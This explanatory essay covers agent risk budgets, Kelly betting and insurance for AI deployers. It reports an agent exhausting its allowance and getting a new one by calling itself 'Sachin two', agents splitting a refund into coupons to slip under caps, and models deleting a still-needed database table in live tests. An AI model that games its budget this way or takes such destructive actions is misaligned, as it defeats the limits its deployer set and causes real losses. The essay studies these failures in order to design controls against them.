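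The small deployer, with 60,000 dollars, could not run a full migration at any of these failure rates. If it could run smaller migrations with proportionally smaller savings, the Kelly stake at a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would be about 52,000 dollars.

That stake is very aggressive, because a single failure would take 87 percent of the reserve, and the deployer would need almost 600 successful migrations, about three years' work, to earn it back. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, but the penalty becomes severe only very close to zero. If a deployer has to accept or refuse a whole migration, and the failure rate is 1 in 2,000, accepting gives the higher expected log wealth even with a reserve of only 100,035 dollars. A failure would then leave the deployer with 35 dollars, too little for any business to pay its staff. Kelly's rule is therefore a poor guide to survival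 unless "reserve" means only the money that the deployer could lose and still operate.

The stake also depends heavily on a failure rate that nobody knows well. Suppose the deployer believes the rate is 1 in 2,000 and puts 87 percent of its reserve at risk, but the true rate is 1 in 400. The deployer still gains about 149 dollars on average from a full-size migration. But its stake exceeds the critical fraction at that failure rate, which is about 64 percent, so its reserve shrinks in the long run. The deployer may not discover the mistake in time, since an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 400 has a 37 percent chance of completing 400 migrations without a failure.

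### Betting a fraction of Kelly

Many people who use Kelly's formula bet only part of the amount it gives, often half. *Bet Sizing at the Frontier*, a post on a personal finance blog, gives two reasons for this. A smaller bet reduces the swings in the bettor's money, and it protects them if they have overestimated the odds.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation that shows both the benefit and the drawback. Each simulated bettor started with $1,000 and made 700 favourable bets, which paid back $1.14 on average per dollar staked. The simulation ran 1,000 times for each strategy.

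| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 17,269 dollars | 8,043 dollars |
| Lowest final wealth | 18 dollars | 145 dollars |
| Runs ending above 500 dollars | 916 | 990 |
| Runs ending above 100,000 dollars | 166 | 1 |

For the migration agent, half Kelly at a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 means risking 44 percent of the reserve. That is below the critical fraction of 64 percent, so the reserve would still grow in the long run if the true failure rate were 1 in 400, five times the estimate. But a single failure would destroy that 44 percent.

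The standard formulas for fractional Kelly can be badly wrong about such losses. One of them gives the chance that a bettor's money ever falls to a share a of its starting value as

a^(2/k − 1)

where k is the fraction of full Kelly. The chance of ever losing half is 50 percent at full Kelly and 12.5 percent at half Kelly. The formula comes from a model in which wealth moves in a stream of tiny steps. The bettor can reduce the stake continuously on the way down, and the average and variance of the returns are all that matters. Ziemba notes that the usual theory of fractional Kelly is exact only for lognormal investments, a model with no sudden jumps.

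When a migration fails, the loss comes all at once, so the deployer has no chance to reduce its stake as the loss grows. The variance also doesn't show how large a failure is, because failures are so rare. With the average and variance of the migration returns, the smooth model gives a full Kelly stake of nearly seven times the reserve. A stake of 87 percent is then only about one-eighth Kelly, and the formula puts the chance of ever losing half the reserve at 1 in 30,000. The true chance is at least 18 percent, because a first failure at any point in the first 396 migrations would take the reserve below half its starting value. Half Kelly also keeps only about 60 percent of the growth rate for the migration agent, less than the usual estimate of three quarters.

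### Very large reserves

When the possible loss is small compared with the deployer's reserve, Kelly's rule and the expected-value rule give practically the same answer, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over the range of outcomes. Maximising expected log wealth is then nearly the same as maximising expected gain minus a small deduction for risk, roughly the average squared gain or loss divided by twice the reserve.

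For the large deployer, which has 60 million dollars, that deduction is about 4 cents per migration, compared with an expected gain of 350 dollars. Under both rules, migrations stop being worthwhile at a failure rate of about 1 in 251. So the argument for survivable losses still allows the large deployer to go by measured reliability for this work, as long as failures don't happen hundreds at a time.

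### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson accepted the mathematics behind Kelly's rule but spent decades arguing against it as general advice. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he conceded that someone who maximises average log wealth will almost certainly beat him in the end. But he was acting on his "own tastes for risk", not trying to beat other people. Someone should bet less than Kelly's rule prescribes if they fear losses more than the logarithm implies, and more if they fear them less.

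Samuelson also disputed the idea that repeating a risky bet makes it safe. He once offered some colleagues a coin toss that would win them 200 dollars or lose them 100. One refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets because the law of averages would then protect him. Samuelson proved that this is inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series could lead to. The series makes an overall loss unlikely, but raises the worst possible loss to 10,000 dollars. He thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets that each risked 1 dollar to win 2, which would spread the original risk over many tosses and keep the worst possible loss at 100 dollars.

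Ziemba, who defends Kelly investing, agrees with much of this. In his simulation, a bettor with 700 favourable bets could lose 98 percent of the starting money. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the Kelly strategy can need a great many bets to outperform others when the risks are high, as in many business ventures. The migration agent fails about once in ten years, so a small firm could close for unrelated reasons before its results came near the long-run average.

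Kelly described a case in which his rule doesn't apply. If a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week and he can't reinvest his winnings, he should maximise his expected winnings each week. A department of a large company might be in this position if head office gave it a fresh loss budget every month. The small deployer also pays out its profits, but nobody replaces its reserve after a loss, so Kelly's exception doesn't justify ignoring its risk of ruin.

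### The dispute over ergodicity

The physicist Ole Peters has tried to justify Kelly's rule without appealing to a gambler's taste for risk. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), he distinguishes the average across many gamblers at one moment from the growth of one gambler's wealth over time. A process is called ergodic if the two averages agree. Betting a fixed share of one's wealth is not ergodic, because gains and losses multiply.

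Imagine thousands of overconfident deployers, each risking 87 percent of its reserve on an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 400. Their average reserve grows by about 0.13 percent per migration, because a few lucky ones become extremely rich. But almost every deployer's reserve shrinks in the long run, by about 0.17 percent per migration. Peters argues that a person lives through only one history and should therefore maximise growth over time. For gambles that multiply wealth, this gives the same answer as Kelly's rule and the logarithmic utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Peters considers his justification better, because people who are free to choose any utility function can use that choice to excuse reckless behaviour.

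Economists usually reply that expected utility theory never assumed the two averages were equal. People can use the theory to rank whole distributions of final wealth, including those produced by a thousand compounding bets, and they may reasonably rank them differently. Choosing the strategy with the highest long-run growth rate is itself a preference, and for compounding bets it amounts to choosing log utility. An owner who really valued every dollar equally would bet everything for the tiny chance of a vast fortune, even knowing that this usually ends in bankruptcy.

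Some experimental evidence supports Peters's theory as a description of behaviour. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), people chose between gambles that either multiplied their wealth by some factor or changed it by a fixed amount. Their choices were close to log utility in the first case and close to risk neutrality in the second, as the theory predicts. This is evidence against a single fixed taste for risk, but it doesn't show that people ought to maximise growth.

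The economists seem right that nobody can derive a goal from the mathematics of growth alone. Peters's distinction is still useful to a deployer, because the average across many firms can be positive even when most of them are heading for ruin.

### The argument that Kelly is too timid

Some critics think that Kelly's rule is too cautious. The forum post *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* describes a game in which a player flips two fair coins, losing the stake if both land heads and doubling it otherwise. Kelly's formula gives a stake of half the player's wealth, which most people would find alarmingly high. The post argues that this is too low for most readers, because the formula assumes log utility, which treats bankruptcy as infinitely bad. A newly qualified doctor with no savings still has decades of earnings ahead and probably a family that would help her.

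The post therefore counts future earnings as part of wealth. If they add 20 percent to the player's current wealth, the right stake rises from 50 to 60 percent of the money in hand. If they exceed current wealth, the player should bet everything. Some commenters replied that real bettors rarely know their odds exactly, and that someone who repeatedly bets too much grows poorer even as the expected value rises. The author accepts the first point and limits the advice to situations with a real advantage and no skilled opponent. He responds to the second that long-run growth is only one possible goal, which is close to Samuelson's position.

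An agent deployer may well have a real advantage and no opponent, but future earnings protect a business only if it can get at them in time. A shop with 60,000 dollars in the bank and a reliable income might be able to borrow another 50,000 after a failed migration, in which case its loss capacity was 110,000 dollars all along. If the bank refuses to lend, the shop can't pay its suppliers with next year's sales. The failure may also destroy future earnings, since customers whose records were lost are likely to leave.

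### Avoiding ruin without Kelly's rule

Much of this criticism concerns how fast a deployer should try to grow. The weaker claim that a deployer should avoid a substantial chance of ruin when the cost is reasonable doesn't depend on log utility or an infinite series of bets.

Even owners who care only about average results can have reason to accept a cap on losses. Without a cap, the owners who value their business at 500,000 dollars on top of its reserve gain about 120 dollars per migration on average, after allowing for the risk of closure. With losses capped at 20,000 dollars, the average direct loss is 10 dollars and the risk of closure costs less than 1 dollar, so they gain about 390 dollars before paying for the cap. They should therefore be willing to pay up to about 270 dollars per migration for it. Neither Samuelson's point about tastes nor the dispute over ergodicity affects this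 calculation.

The result would change if the cap cost 300 dollars per migration. Owners who cared only about averages would then accept the 9.5 percent risk, and ruin theory gives them no reason not to. More cautious owners would pay the 300 dollars or give up the agent. At that price, the survivable-loss view depends on a taste for safety, as Samuelson said of Kelly's rule. Most small business owners probably have that taste, because the business is often their main source of income and they can't spread the risk as a shareholder can.

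The argument about future income bears more directly on the weaker claim, because it concerns how bad ruin is. A programmer who runs a small web service in the evenings might lose the service and still have a salary. The owners of a start-up with two months of cash and no other prospects may have little to lose from a gamble. For these owners, losing the business is a limited loss, which they might sensibly risk for a large gain. The loss would be less limited for a family whose home is security for their shop's loan.

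Capping losses does not eliminate the chance of ruin. Samuelson observed that even a casino with the odds in its favour can be ruined by a run of bad luck. The deployer with capped losses still has a 1-in-6,600 chance of three failures in a year. It could reduce that risk further by lowering the cap to 10,000 dollars, but it might then have to split each migration into ten batches and check every one. The deployer's owners have to decide how much of the agent's savings they would give up for the extra safety.

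## Turning loss capacity into limits on an agent's actions

To keep an agent's losses survivable, a deployer needs an estimate of how much it can afford to lose, which it can make from its own accounts, and software that keeps the agent's losses within that amount. Hao-Hsuan Chen, a researcher in risk management and insurance at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, set out a detailed design for such software in two papers in May 2026.

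### Computing loss capacity

*Assessment of Free Risk Capacity under Liquidity Considerations in International Companies* finds that companies lack scientific methods for measuring how much risk they can bear. The paper derives the figure from liquidity, the money a company can pay out when bills fall due. A small business could do something similar with one line of arithmetic:

loss capacity = free cash + credit + insurance payments − shortfall until recovery

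The shortfall is the amount by which fixed obligations, such as wages, rent and loan payments, exceed income after a failure. Suppose the small deployer in the migration example has 90,000 dollars in cash, an unused credit line of 30,000 dollars and no insurance for this kind of loss. After a bad failure some customers would leave, and for six months its income would fall short of its obligations by 10,000 dollars a month. Its loss capacity is 90,000 + 30,000 − 60,000, or 60,000 dollars. If recovery took nine months, the capacity would be 30,000 dollars.

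Credit and insurance count toward loss capacity only if the money arrives in time. An insurance payment that takes four months to arrive is little help with this month's wages. Credit may also be unavailable when the deployer needs it. Many loans have covenants, which are conditions such as keeping a minimum level of equity. Rödl's *Financial resilience* explains that a breach can give the lender the right to end the loan. A large loss can cause such a breach, so the deployer may lose its credit line just when it has to cover the loss.

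Cash is more dependable. JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Small business cash liquidity in 25 metro areas* measures it in cash buffer days, the number of days a firm could pay its usual outgoings from cash if income stopped. A firm with 15 buffer days and no credit has no loss capacity if a failure would stop its income for a month.

### Setting the loss budget

The agent's loss limit should be less than the full 60,000 dollars, because a large customer may pay late or a server may fail in the same quarter. According to Controller Akademie's *The Blind Spot of Business Administration* (2020), a firm's future risk of insolvency depends on its expected earnings, its equity and liquidity, and all its earnings risks combined.

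Suppose the small deployer holds 40,000 dollars in reserve and gives the agent a loss budget of 20,000 dollars a quarter. The owners need to recalculate their loss capacity before each renewal, because losing the full budget four quarters in a row would cost 80,000 dollars.

They also have to decide what counts against the budget. The Delegation Risk Framework's *5-Minute Introduction* counts expected losses. In its example, a chatbot with an expected loss of $56 a month fits easily within a $500 budget. By that method, the same budget would also cover ten migrations a month, each with an expected loss of $50, even though any one of them could put the small deployer out of business. A budget meant to prevent ruin has to count the large losses an action could cause, even if they are unlikely.

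### Seven classes of action

Chen sorts actions into seven classes based on each tool's technical specification rather than the agent's description of what it is doing. Each class has a safe default.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Look up an order | None needed, the action runs |
| Adding | Save an internal note | None needed, the action runs |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a set cap | None needed, the action runs |
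| Reversible change | Update a customer's address | Record the change without applying it |
| Destructive change | Delete a database table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

An action that fits several classes goes into the one that is hardest to undo. For example, a bank transfer that also commits the firm to a supplier counts as an external commitment rather than a large payment. The cap on small payments stays the same however much budget is left, so a deployer with a large budget can't treat large refunds as small ones. The deployer also has to set the safe defaults in advance, because otherwise it could choose whichever default made an action's potential loss look small.

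### The charge and the gate

Each risky action uses up some of the budget. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines the charge as the risk of the action minus the risk of its safe default:

charge = ρ(loss if the action runs) − ρ(loss if the safe default runs)

The second term is there because holding an action back can also cause losses. For example, a customer may leave if their refund stays in a drafts folder. If the action is less risky than its default, the charge is zero.

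Here ρ is a risk measure, a rule that turns a range of possible losses into one number and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Chen requires it to be time-consistent: if one course of action is sure to look at least as risky as another tomorrow, it must look at least as risky today. Expected shortfall can fail this test when someone recalculates it at each step. Chen's reference measure, which passes, is

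ρ(L) = (1/γ) ln E[e^(γL)]

where a larger γ means more caution. The choice of γ matters enormously for rare losses. Take the deletion of old records at the end of a migration, with its 1-in-2,000 chance of losing 100,000 dollars, and assume that logging the proposal instead costs nothing. The charge is about 160 dollars if γ is 1/50,000, about 1,400 dollars if γ is 1/20,000, and about 24,900 dollars if γ is 1/10,000. The expected loss is 50 dollars throughout.

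Working out the exact charge for every action would take too long, so the software uses a cautious estimate. A gate compares this estimate with the remaining budget. If the estimate fits, the gate subtracts the full amount from the budget and issues a permit for that exact action. The deduction stands even if nothing goes wrong. If the estimate doesn't fit, the safe default runs or a person decides. The agent never holds the password to the database or the payment system, and an unused permit becomes invalid if the relevant data change.

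### The budget guarantee

Chen proves that, with a stated probability such as 95 percent, the true charges for all the actions that run total no more than the starting budget. This holds because the gate keeps the budget from falling below zero, so the estimated charges can't total more than the starting budget, and the true charges are no higher than the estimates.

The guarantee holds only if, with the stated probability, every estimate is high enough. A deployer can calibrate the estimates on past actions if new actions resemble them. But the gate changes what the agent does next, so new actions may stop resembling past ones. People also disagree about whether anyone can estimate rare losses well enough.

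Even with perfect estimates, losses can exceed a limit on charges. At a charge of 1,400 dollars per deletion, a budget of 20,000 dollars would allow 14 deletions, any one of which could cost 100,000 dollars. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen therefore also requires the amount reserved for each action to cover the extra loss that action causes, except with some small probability. The probabilities for all the actions must add up to no more than a chosen total, which is 5 percent in the main experiments.

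This still allows ruin when the worst losses are rare enough. Spread evenly over 100 deletions, a total of 5 percent gives each deletion an allowance of 1 in 2,000, which is exactly its chance of going wrong, so reserving nothing would satisfy the condition. The guarantee would be true, since the chance of any failure in 100 deletions is about 4.9 percent, but it would not limit the size of that failure. Value at risk has the same weakness. To rule out ruin, a deployer has to reserve the largest loss that each action could cause, or choose a total well below the probability of disaster.

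### One quarter with a budget of 20,000 dollars

Suppose the small deployer uses the stricter risk measure, the largest possible loss. Besides migrations, its agent now handles refunds and orders equipment. All amounts are in dollars.

| Action | Largest loss if it runs | Largest loss from the safe default | Charge | Result | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 3,000 addresses, keeping the old ones | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 | Runs | 18,500 |
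| Refund 4,000 to a customer | 4,000 | 500 | 3,500 | Runs | 15,000 |
| Order equipment for 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | Runs | 7,000 |
| Delete old records after a migration | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | Logged | 7,000 |
| Place a second, identical order | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | Passed to a person | 7,000 |

The deletion would have exceeded the budget even at the start of the quarter. The second order was no riskier than the first, but by then too little of the budget was left to cover it. Chen's gate is designed so that its decisions depend on the sequence of actions.

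The three actions that ran have used 13,000 dollars of the budget, but together they could lose 14,500 dollars. The charges leave out the other 1,500 dollars because the deployer would have risked that much by waiting. A deployer close to its limit should reserve the full amounts. The reserve then covers the losses even if every action fails for the same reason on the same day, so the deployer doesn't have to assume that failures are independent.

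### Splitting an action into parts

An agent could get round a limit on single actions by taking many small ones. Chen therefore charges for the running total. The software adds up exposure, such as money refunded, within a boundary the deployer defines, for example one legal entity, one currency, one type of action and one quarter. If Φ(E) is the total charge for an exposure of E, an action that raises the exposure from E₁ to E₂ incurs a charge of Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁). In the sum of these charges, the intermediate terms cancel. The total depends only on the starting and final exposure, so splitting an action can't reduce it.

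Chen tested this with a 500-dollar refund and the formula Φ(E) = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero below 50 dollars, where E is the running total paid out. A single refund incurs a charge of 675. If the agent instead issues ten 50-dollar coupons, the first adds no charge and the other nine add 75 each, for the same total. Under an earlier version of the rules, each coupon fell below the cap on small payments, so the agent could give away all 500 dollars without any charge.

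Equal totals did not fully solve the problem. With a budget of 500, the gate would block the single refund but allow the first seven coupons, worth 350 dollars. Chen therefore requires the software to price a whole bundle before any part of it runs. This works only if the software recognises the coupons as a bundle.

The result on splitting has two assumptions. First, the software must register each change in exposure before it prices the next action. Second, past actions within the boundary must affect the chance of loss only through the total exposure. The chance of loss may also depend on outside conditions, provided the agent can't reset them by opening a new session or relabelling an action. Chen warns that the second assumption "fails by default for naive boundary designs".

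A badly drawn boundary can make the budget ineffective. In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) considers refunds that are free up to 100 dollars within each boundary and cost half of any excess. A refund of 1,000 dollars in one boundary costs 450 dollars. The same refund costs nothing if it is split equally across ten new sessions, each with its own boundary. The remedy is to add up everything under common control and charge for the total.

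Enforcing a budget requires knowing who is acting. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), a talk by an Anthropic engineer, gives the example of an agent that uses up the allowance for "Sachin" and gets a new one by calling itself "Sachin two". Malhotra's team has a separate program attach the identity to every request, so the agent can't change it. The total of all separate budgets must also stay within the loss the deployer can absorb. Four budgets of 20,000 dollars each would expose the small deployer to a loss of 80,000 dollars.

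### Chen's experiments

Chen tested the gate on agents' proposed actions in four settings, using budgets of different sizes, and measured how much authority the gate released. Authority here means the share of proposed actions that ran, generally weighted by severity.

| Setting | Material | Budget that released half the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Refund desk | Simulator with five scenarios | 289 |
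| Online shop | 30 recorded runs of GPT-4o | 576 |
| Airline | 30 recorded runs of GPT-4o | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 recorded runs of three models | 6,457 |

The database needed a budget 22 times as large as the refund desk's. Chen attributes the ranking of the settings to how irreversible the worst action in each one is, from capped refunds to deleting a whole table. The exact ratio means little outside these tests because it depends on loss models that Chen chose. The paper is also inconsistent about the database's budget, which one passage puts above 8,000. The gate reportedly released 55 percent of the authority at 8,000, which fits the lower figure given elsewhere.

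In the refund simulator, where wrongly refusing a customer also counts as a loss, the budget worked better than a fixed cap on each action. A budget of 700 released 77 percent of the authority with an average loss of 147 dollars, while the fixed cap released 75 percent with an average loss of 287 dollars.

The database results show a sharp threshold. At a budget of 6,250, no run deleted a table and the average loss was 227 dollars. At 6,500, the budget covered the deletion and 53 percent of runs carried it out. The average loss rose to 947 dollars, compared with about 1,075 dollars without a gate. The gate checks only whether the budget could absorb the result of a deletion, not whether the deletion is a good idea.

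Chen also tested three models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, live on a real database. One task was to remove a table that seemed unused but was still needed, and the other was to clear out old rows. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs. This result was almost certain in advance, since deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,360, but it confirms that the software enforced the limit.

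With a budget of 6,500, the two GPT models deleted the table in all five runs and lost 1,350 dollars each time. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five runs, for an average loss of 540 dollars per run. So the agent's behaviour still mattered once the budget permitted the action, which supports measuring reliability as well as setting limits. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models.

An agent that malfunctions can look safe in such a test because its invalid requests never reach the gate. In the June follow-up, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid requests about 36 percent of the time. *Insuring Every Action* handles this by finding up to five actions the agent could plausibly have meant and recording the highest charge among them.

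### Where the budget comes from

Chen's papers take the budget as given. They explain how to allocate 500 or 6,500 units of reserve, but not how a deployer should derive that number from its cash, credit and obligations. Deployers have to work that out themselves, and the two in the migration example would get very different results. The large one does 50 migrations a quarter and could reserve the full 100,000 dollars for each with a budget of 5 million dollars, a twelfth of its loss capacity. The small one can't reserve enough for a single migration.

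Other budgets for agents also leave out the deployer's finances. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for an agent's tool calls and computing use at levels that 95 percent of harmless past runs stayed within. When an agent exceeds a threshold, the software prompts it to reconsider and raises the threshold by half, so these thresholds don't cap the loss. RATION also enforces hard limits that the user states, such as 200 dollars per transfer. Malhotra recommends an hourly allowance of changes that refills over time, and a second person's approval for anything the agent can't undo. One agent deleted about 200 computing jobs in 90 seconds, and such an allowance would have stopped it after a few tens of deletions. But the allowance would be the same for a firm that could survive those deletions as for one that couldn't.

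### The cost of a tight budget

Cautious estimates use up the budget quickly. In the June follow-up, Chen reports an average reserve of about 7,131, roughly five times the loss of about 1,350 that the actions caused. The gate keeps the difference reserved even after an action turns out well, so it may block useful work late in the quarter even if little has gone wrong. *Beyond Code Generation* calls this kind of waste under-delegation, as when an expensive engineer does repetitive work that an agent could do safely.

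The cost depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the agent copies the records in each migration and a technician spends $30 of time checking the deletion. The checks would cost $6,000 a year, against savings of $80,000. If the technician had to redo the whole migration, there would be no savings. Chen doesn't claim that the gate improves results overall, partly because it may keep refusing an agent that has no safer alternative.

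Returning reserves to the budget once an action has proved harmless would let the agent do more work. This is reasonable for a refund the customer was clearly owed, but dangerous for deleted records, because the loss may go unnoticed until the annual audit.

### An AI that may work against the deployer

A loss budget treats harm as a possible accident. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model a designer who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned (it pursues the designer's goals) or misaligned (it does as much harm as it can). The AI chooses which patients receive a risky treatment. Each patient who benefits counts as 1, each patient harmed as −1 and each untreated patient as 0. The designer knows how often treatment helps in each age group, but not which individuals it will help.

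The designer can set the share of each group that the AI treats and restrict the information it uses to choose them. Suppose treatment helps 4/9 of a group, and the AI treats 4/9 of the group using unrestricted information. The net benefit can range from 4/9, if the AI treats only people who are helped, to −4/9, if it treats only people who are harmed. Halving the treatment rate halves both figures, so with unrestricted information, limiting the number of treatments reduces the danger but never improves the ratio of possible gain to possible harm. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should not use this AI at all.

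Restricting the AI's information can improve the ratio of possible gain to possible harm. Suppose the designer limits the information so that the AI can't single out any set of patients with less than a one-third chance of benefiting, and lets it treat a sixth of the group. The best case is now 1/6 and the worst case −1/18, so the possible gain is three times the possible harm. A designer who puts 5/8 of the weight on the worst case would find this worthwhile.

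As the designer accepts a worse worst case, they delegate decisions to the AI one group at a time, starting with the group in which the chance that treatment helps is closest to one half. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, treatment helps 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75, and 1/10 of those over 75. A very cautious designer delegates no decisions. As caution decreases, the designer delegates the youngest group first, then the middle group, and finally the oldest. The oldest group comes last because withholding treatment is already a good rule there, and a misaligned AI could harm many people. The restrictions on information within each group also loosen as the designer becomes less cautious. Herrmann and colleagues also recommend delegating only some kinds of decision, but they judge each kind by its average result.

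*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), the first version of the paper, gives a simpler case of limiting an AI's reach. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI's information separates only 1 percent of them from the rest, the AI can cause at most 1 percent to be mistreated.

The model is deliberately extreme. Its AI is either entirely helpful or entirely hostile, and the designer makes only one decision, so there is no track record to learn from. The model also doesn't include a reserve that could run out. The weight on the worst case is a matter of preference, but a deployer that could go out of business after one failure has good reason to set it high. Chen's refund simulator suggests that budgets can do better when the agent isn't hostile, since the budget of 700 kept 77 percent of the authority while cutting the loss by about half.

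Letting the migration agent delete only records that have a tested backup is roughly equivalent to restricting information. If a bad deletion then cost at most $5,000 to repair, the charge would fall from $100,000 to $5,000, which would fit within the $7,000 left in the small deployer's budget.

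## The case for insuring the loss instead

Few shopkeepers have enough savings to rebuild after a fire, so they rely on insurance. Insurance might also let a small deployer give its agent as much authority as a large one does. The small deployer in the migration example can't absorb a loss of 100,000 dollars with its reserve of 60,000 dollars, but it could pay a yearly premium to an insurer that collects from many such deployers. It would then no longer have to limit the agent's authority to what its own reserve can cover.

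### Pooling independent losses

Suppose 1,000 small deployers run the migration agent, each with about a 10 percent chance a year of losing 100,000 dollars. The fair premium, which covers only the average loss, is about 10,000 dollars a year. Each deployer saves 80,000 dollars a year in labour, so after paying the premium it would keep 70,000 and no longer face a 9.5 percent yearly risk of closing. A real insurer has to charge more to cover its own costs, but at 15,000 dollars the deployer would still keep 65,000. Owners who value their business at 500,000 dollars on top of its reserve should be willing to pay over 50,000 dollars a year if they have no cheaper way to avoid ruin.

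If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or 10 million dollars. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year differs from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) × 100,000, or about 950,000 dollars. Claims would exceed 13 million dollars in only about one year in 1,000, so an insurer with 12 million dollars in premiums and 1 million in reserve could almost always pay them. Without insurance, each deployer would need another 40,000 dollars to cover a failure, or 40 million dollars in total.

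The pool protects deployers by dividing the risk, as in Samuelson's account of insurance. Each deployer bears a thousandth of the pool's total losses instead of all of its own, which reduces the standard deviation of its yearly loss from 30,000 dollars to about 950 dollars.

### When one cause hits many deployers

If a faulty model update made half of the 1,000 agents delete records too early, all in the same week, claims would reach 50 million dollars. An insurer with 13 million dollars could pay each of the 500 affected deployers only 26,000 dollars. Each would be left with a loss of 74,000 dollars, more than it could absorb, so all 500 would close despite being insured.

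Adding more deployers to the pool doesn't solve this. Let σ be the standard deviation of one deployer's yearly loss, n the number of deployers, and r the correlation between any two deployers' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always lose the same amount together. Then

variance of the average loss = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) × r × σ²

As n grows, the first part approaches zero and the second approaches r × σ². This remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

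Even a small correlation matters. Suppose the faulty update happens once every 50 years on average, and in all other years each deployer has an independent 9.2 percent chance of failure. The average loss is still 10,000 dollars a year, and the correlation r is only about 0.036.

| Deployers in the pool | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent failures | With the shared update |
|---|---|---|
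| 1 | 30,000 dollars | 30,000 dollars |
| 100 | 3,000 dollars | 6,400 dollars |
| 1,000 | 950 dollars | 5,800 dollars |
| 1 million | 30 dollars | 5,700 dollars |

An insurer could still cover the bad year by holding 50 million dollars. Premiums would supply about 10 million and investors the other 40 million, which is as much as the deployers would have needed to protect themselves separately. This might be affordable, because if investors wanted 8 percent a year on their money, each premium would rise by 3,200 dollars. But the insurer would have to know that such an update comes once in 50 years rather than once in five, and that it hits half of its customers rather than nearly all.

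Many deployers could plausibly suffer losses from the same cause, because so many agents run on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identifies this concentration as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers may be able to absorb one customer's very large loss but can't readily price a model provider's mistake that hits many customers at once.

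Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the model provider, at least for now. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of this market.) The exclusion would keep the insurer solvent, but it would leave deployers unprotected in the year when half of them fail. In the example, each small deployer would still have a 1 percent yearly chance of ruin from the faulty update, about the same risk as if it had no insurance and an agent that failed a tenth as often.

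Losses can also be correlated within one firm. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI inspection system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, so the manufacturer faces thousands of identical claims instead of a claim over one faulty unit. An insurer that had sold the manufacturer an uncapped policy would have to pay them all.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

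Insured people may take less care because someone else pays for their losses, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insurance for advanced AI, attributes moral hazard to insurers' imperfect knowledge of their customers' precautions and accident risks. It cites a study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance.

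Suppose a technician can check each deletion for 20 dollars and catch half of the bad ones. Over 200 migrations, the checks cost 4,000 dollars and cut the average yearly loss from 10,000 dollars to 5,000. An uninsured deployer should pay for them, especially since they also halve its risk of ruin. A fully insured deployer saves 4,000 dollars by dropping them, and the insurer's expected payments double. If insurers foresee this, they will charge careful deployers the higher premium too.

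The usual remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. With a deductible of 20,000 dollars, the checks would save the deployer an average of 1,000 dollars a year, less than they cost. The deductible would have to be at least 80,000 dollars to justify the checks. The large deployer could easily accept that, but the small one can survive a loss of only 60,000. An insurer that wants the small deployer to keep checking deletions would therefore have to make the checks a condition of the policy and verify them. An equally effective precaution costing only 500 dollars a year would be worthwhile even with the 20,000-dollar deductible.

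A policy limit, the most an insurer will pay, also leaves the customer with a reason to prevent enormous losses. It protects the insurer well. For a small deployer it does little to encourage care, because a loss above the limit would close the business and the owners might not pay the rest anyway. (Owners who can leave customers with an unpaid loss have less reason to insure at all, which is one argument for compulsory insurance.)

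Adverse selection is a different problem, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half the deployers have a 5 percent yearly chance of failure and half have a 15 percent chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart. At a premium of 10,000 dollars, the safer deployers would pay twice their average loss. Those with large reserves would probably drop out, and the premium would have to rise towards 15,000 dollars. Small deployers have more reason to stay insured, since even a 5 percent chance of ruin is serious.

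Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in the 1970s that insurers can sometimes separate the two groups by offering a choice of contracts. Customers who know they are safe will accept a large deductible in return for a low premium, while riskier ones prefer to pay more for full cover. The small deployer is at a disadvantage here too, because it can't afford the large deductible that would identify it as safe.

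An insurer can also test the agents. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use performance tests and simulated attacks when setting premiums, because agents change too quickly for past claims to remain a good guide. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a 2026 study of insurance pricing, proposes estimating losses from records of what an agent did. Measured reliability would then affect the deployer's premium instead of directly determining the agent's authority.

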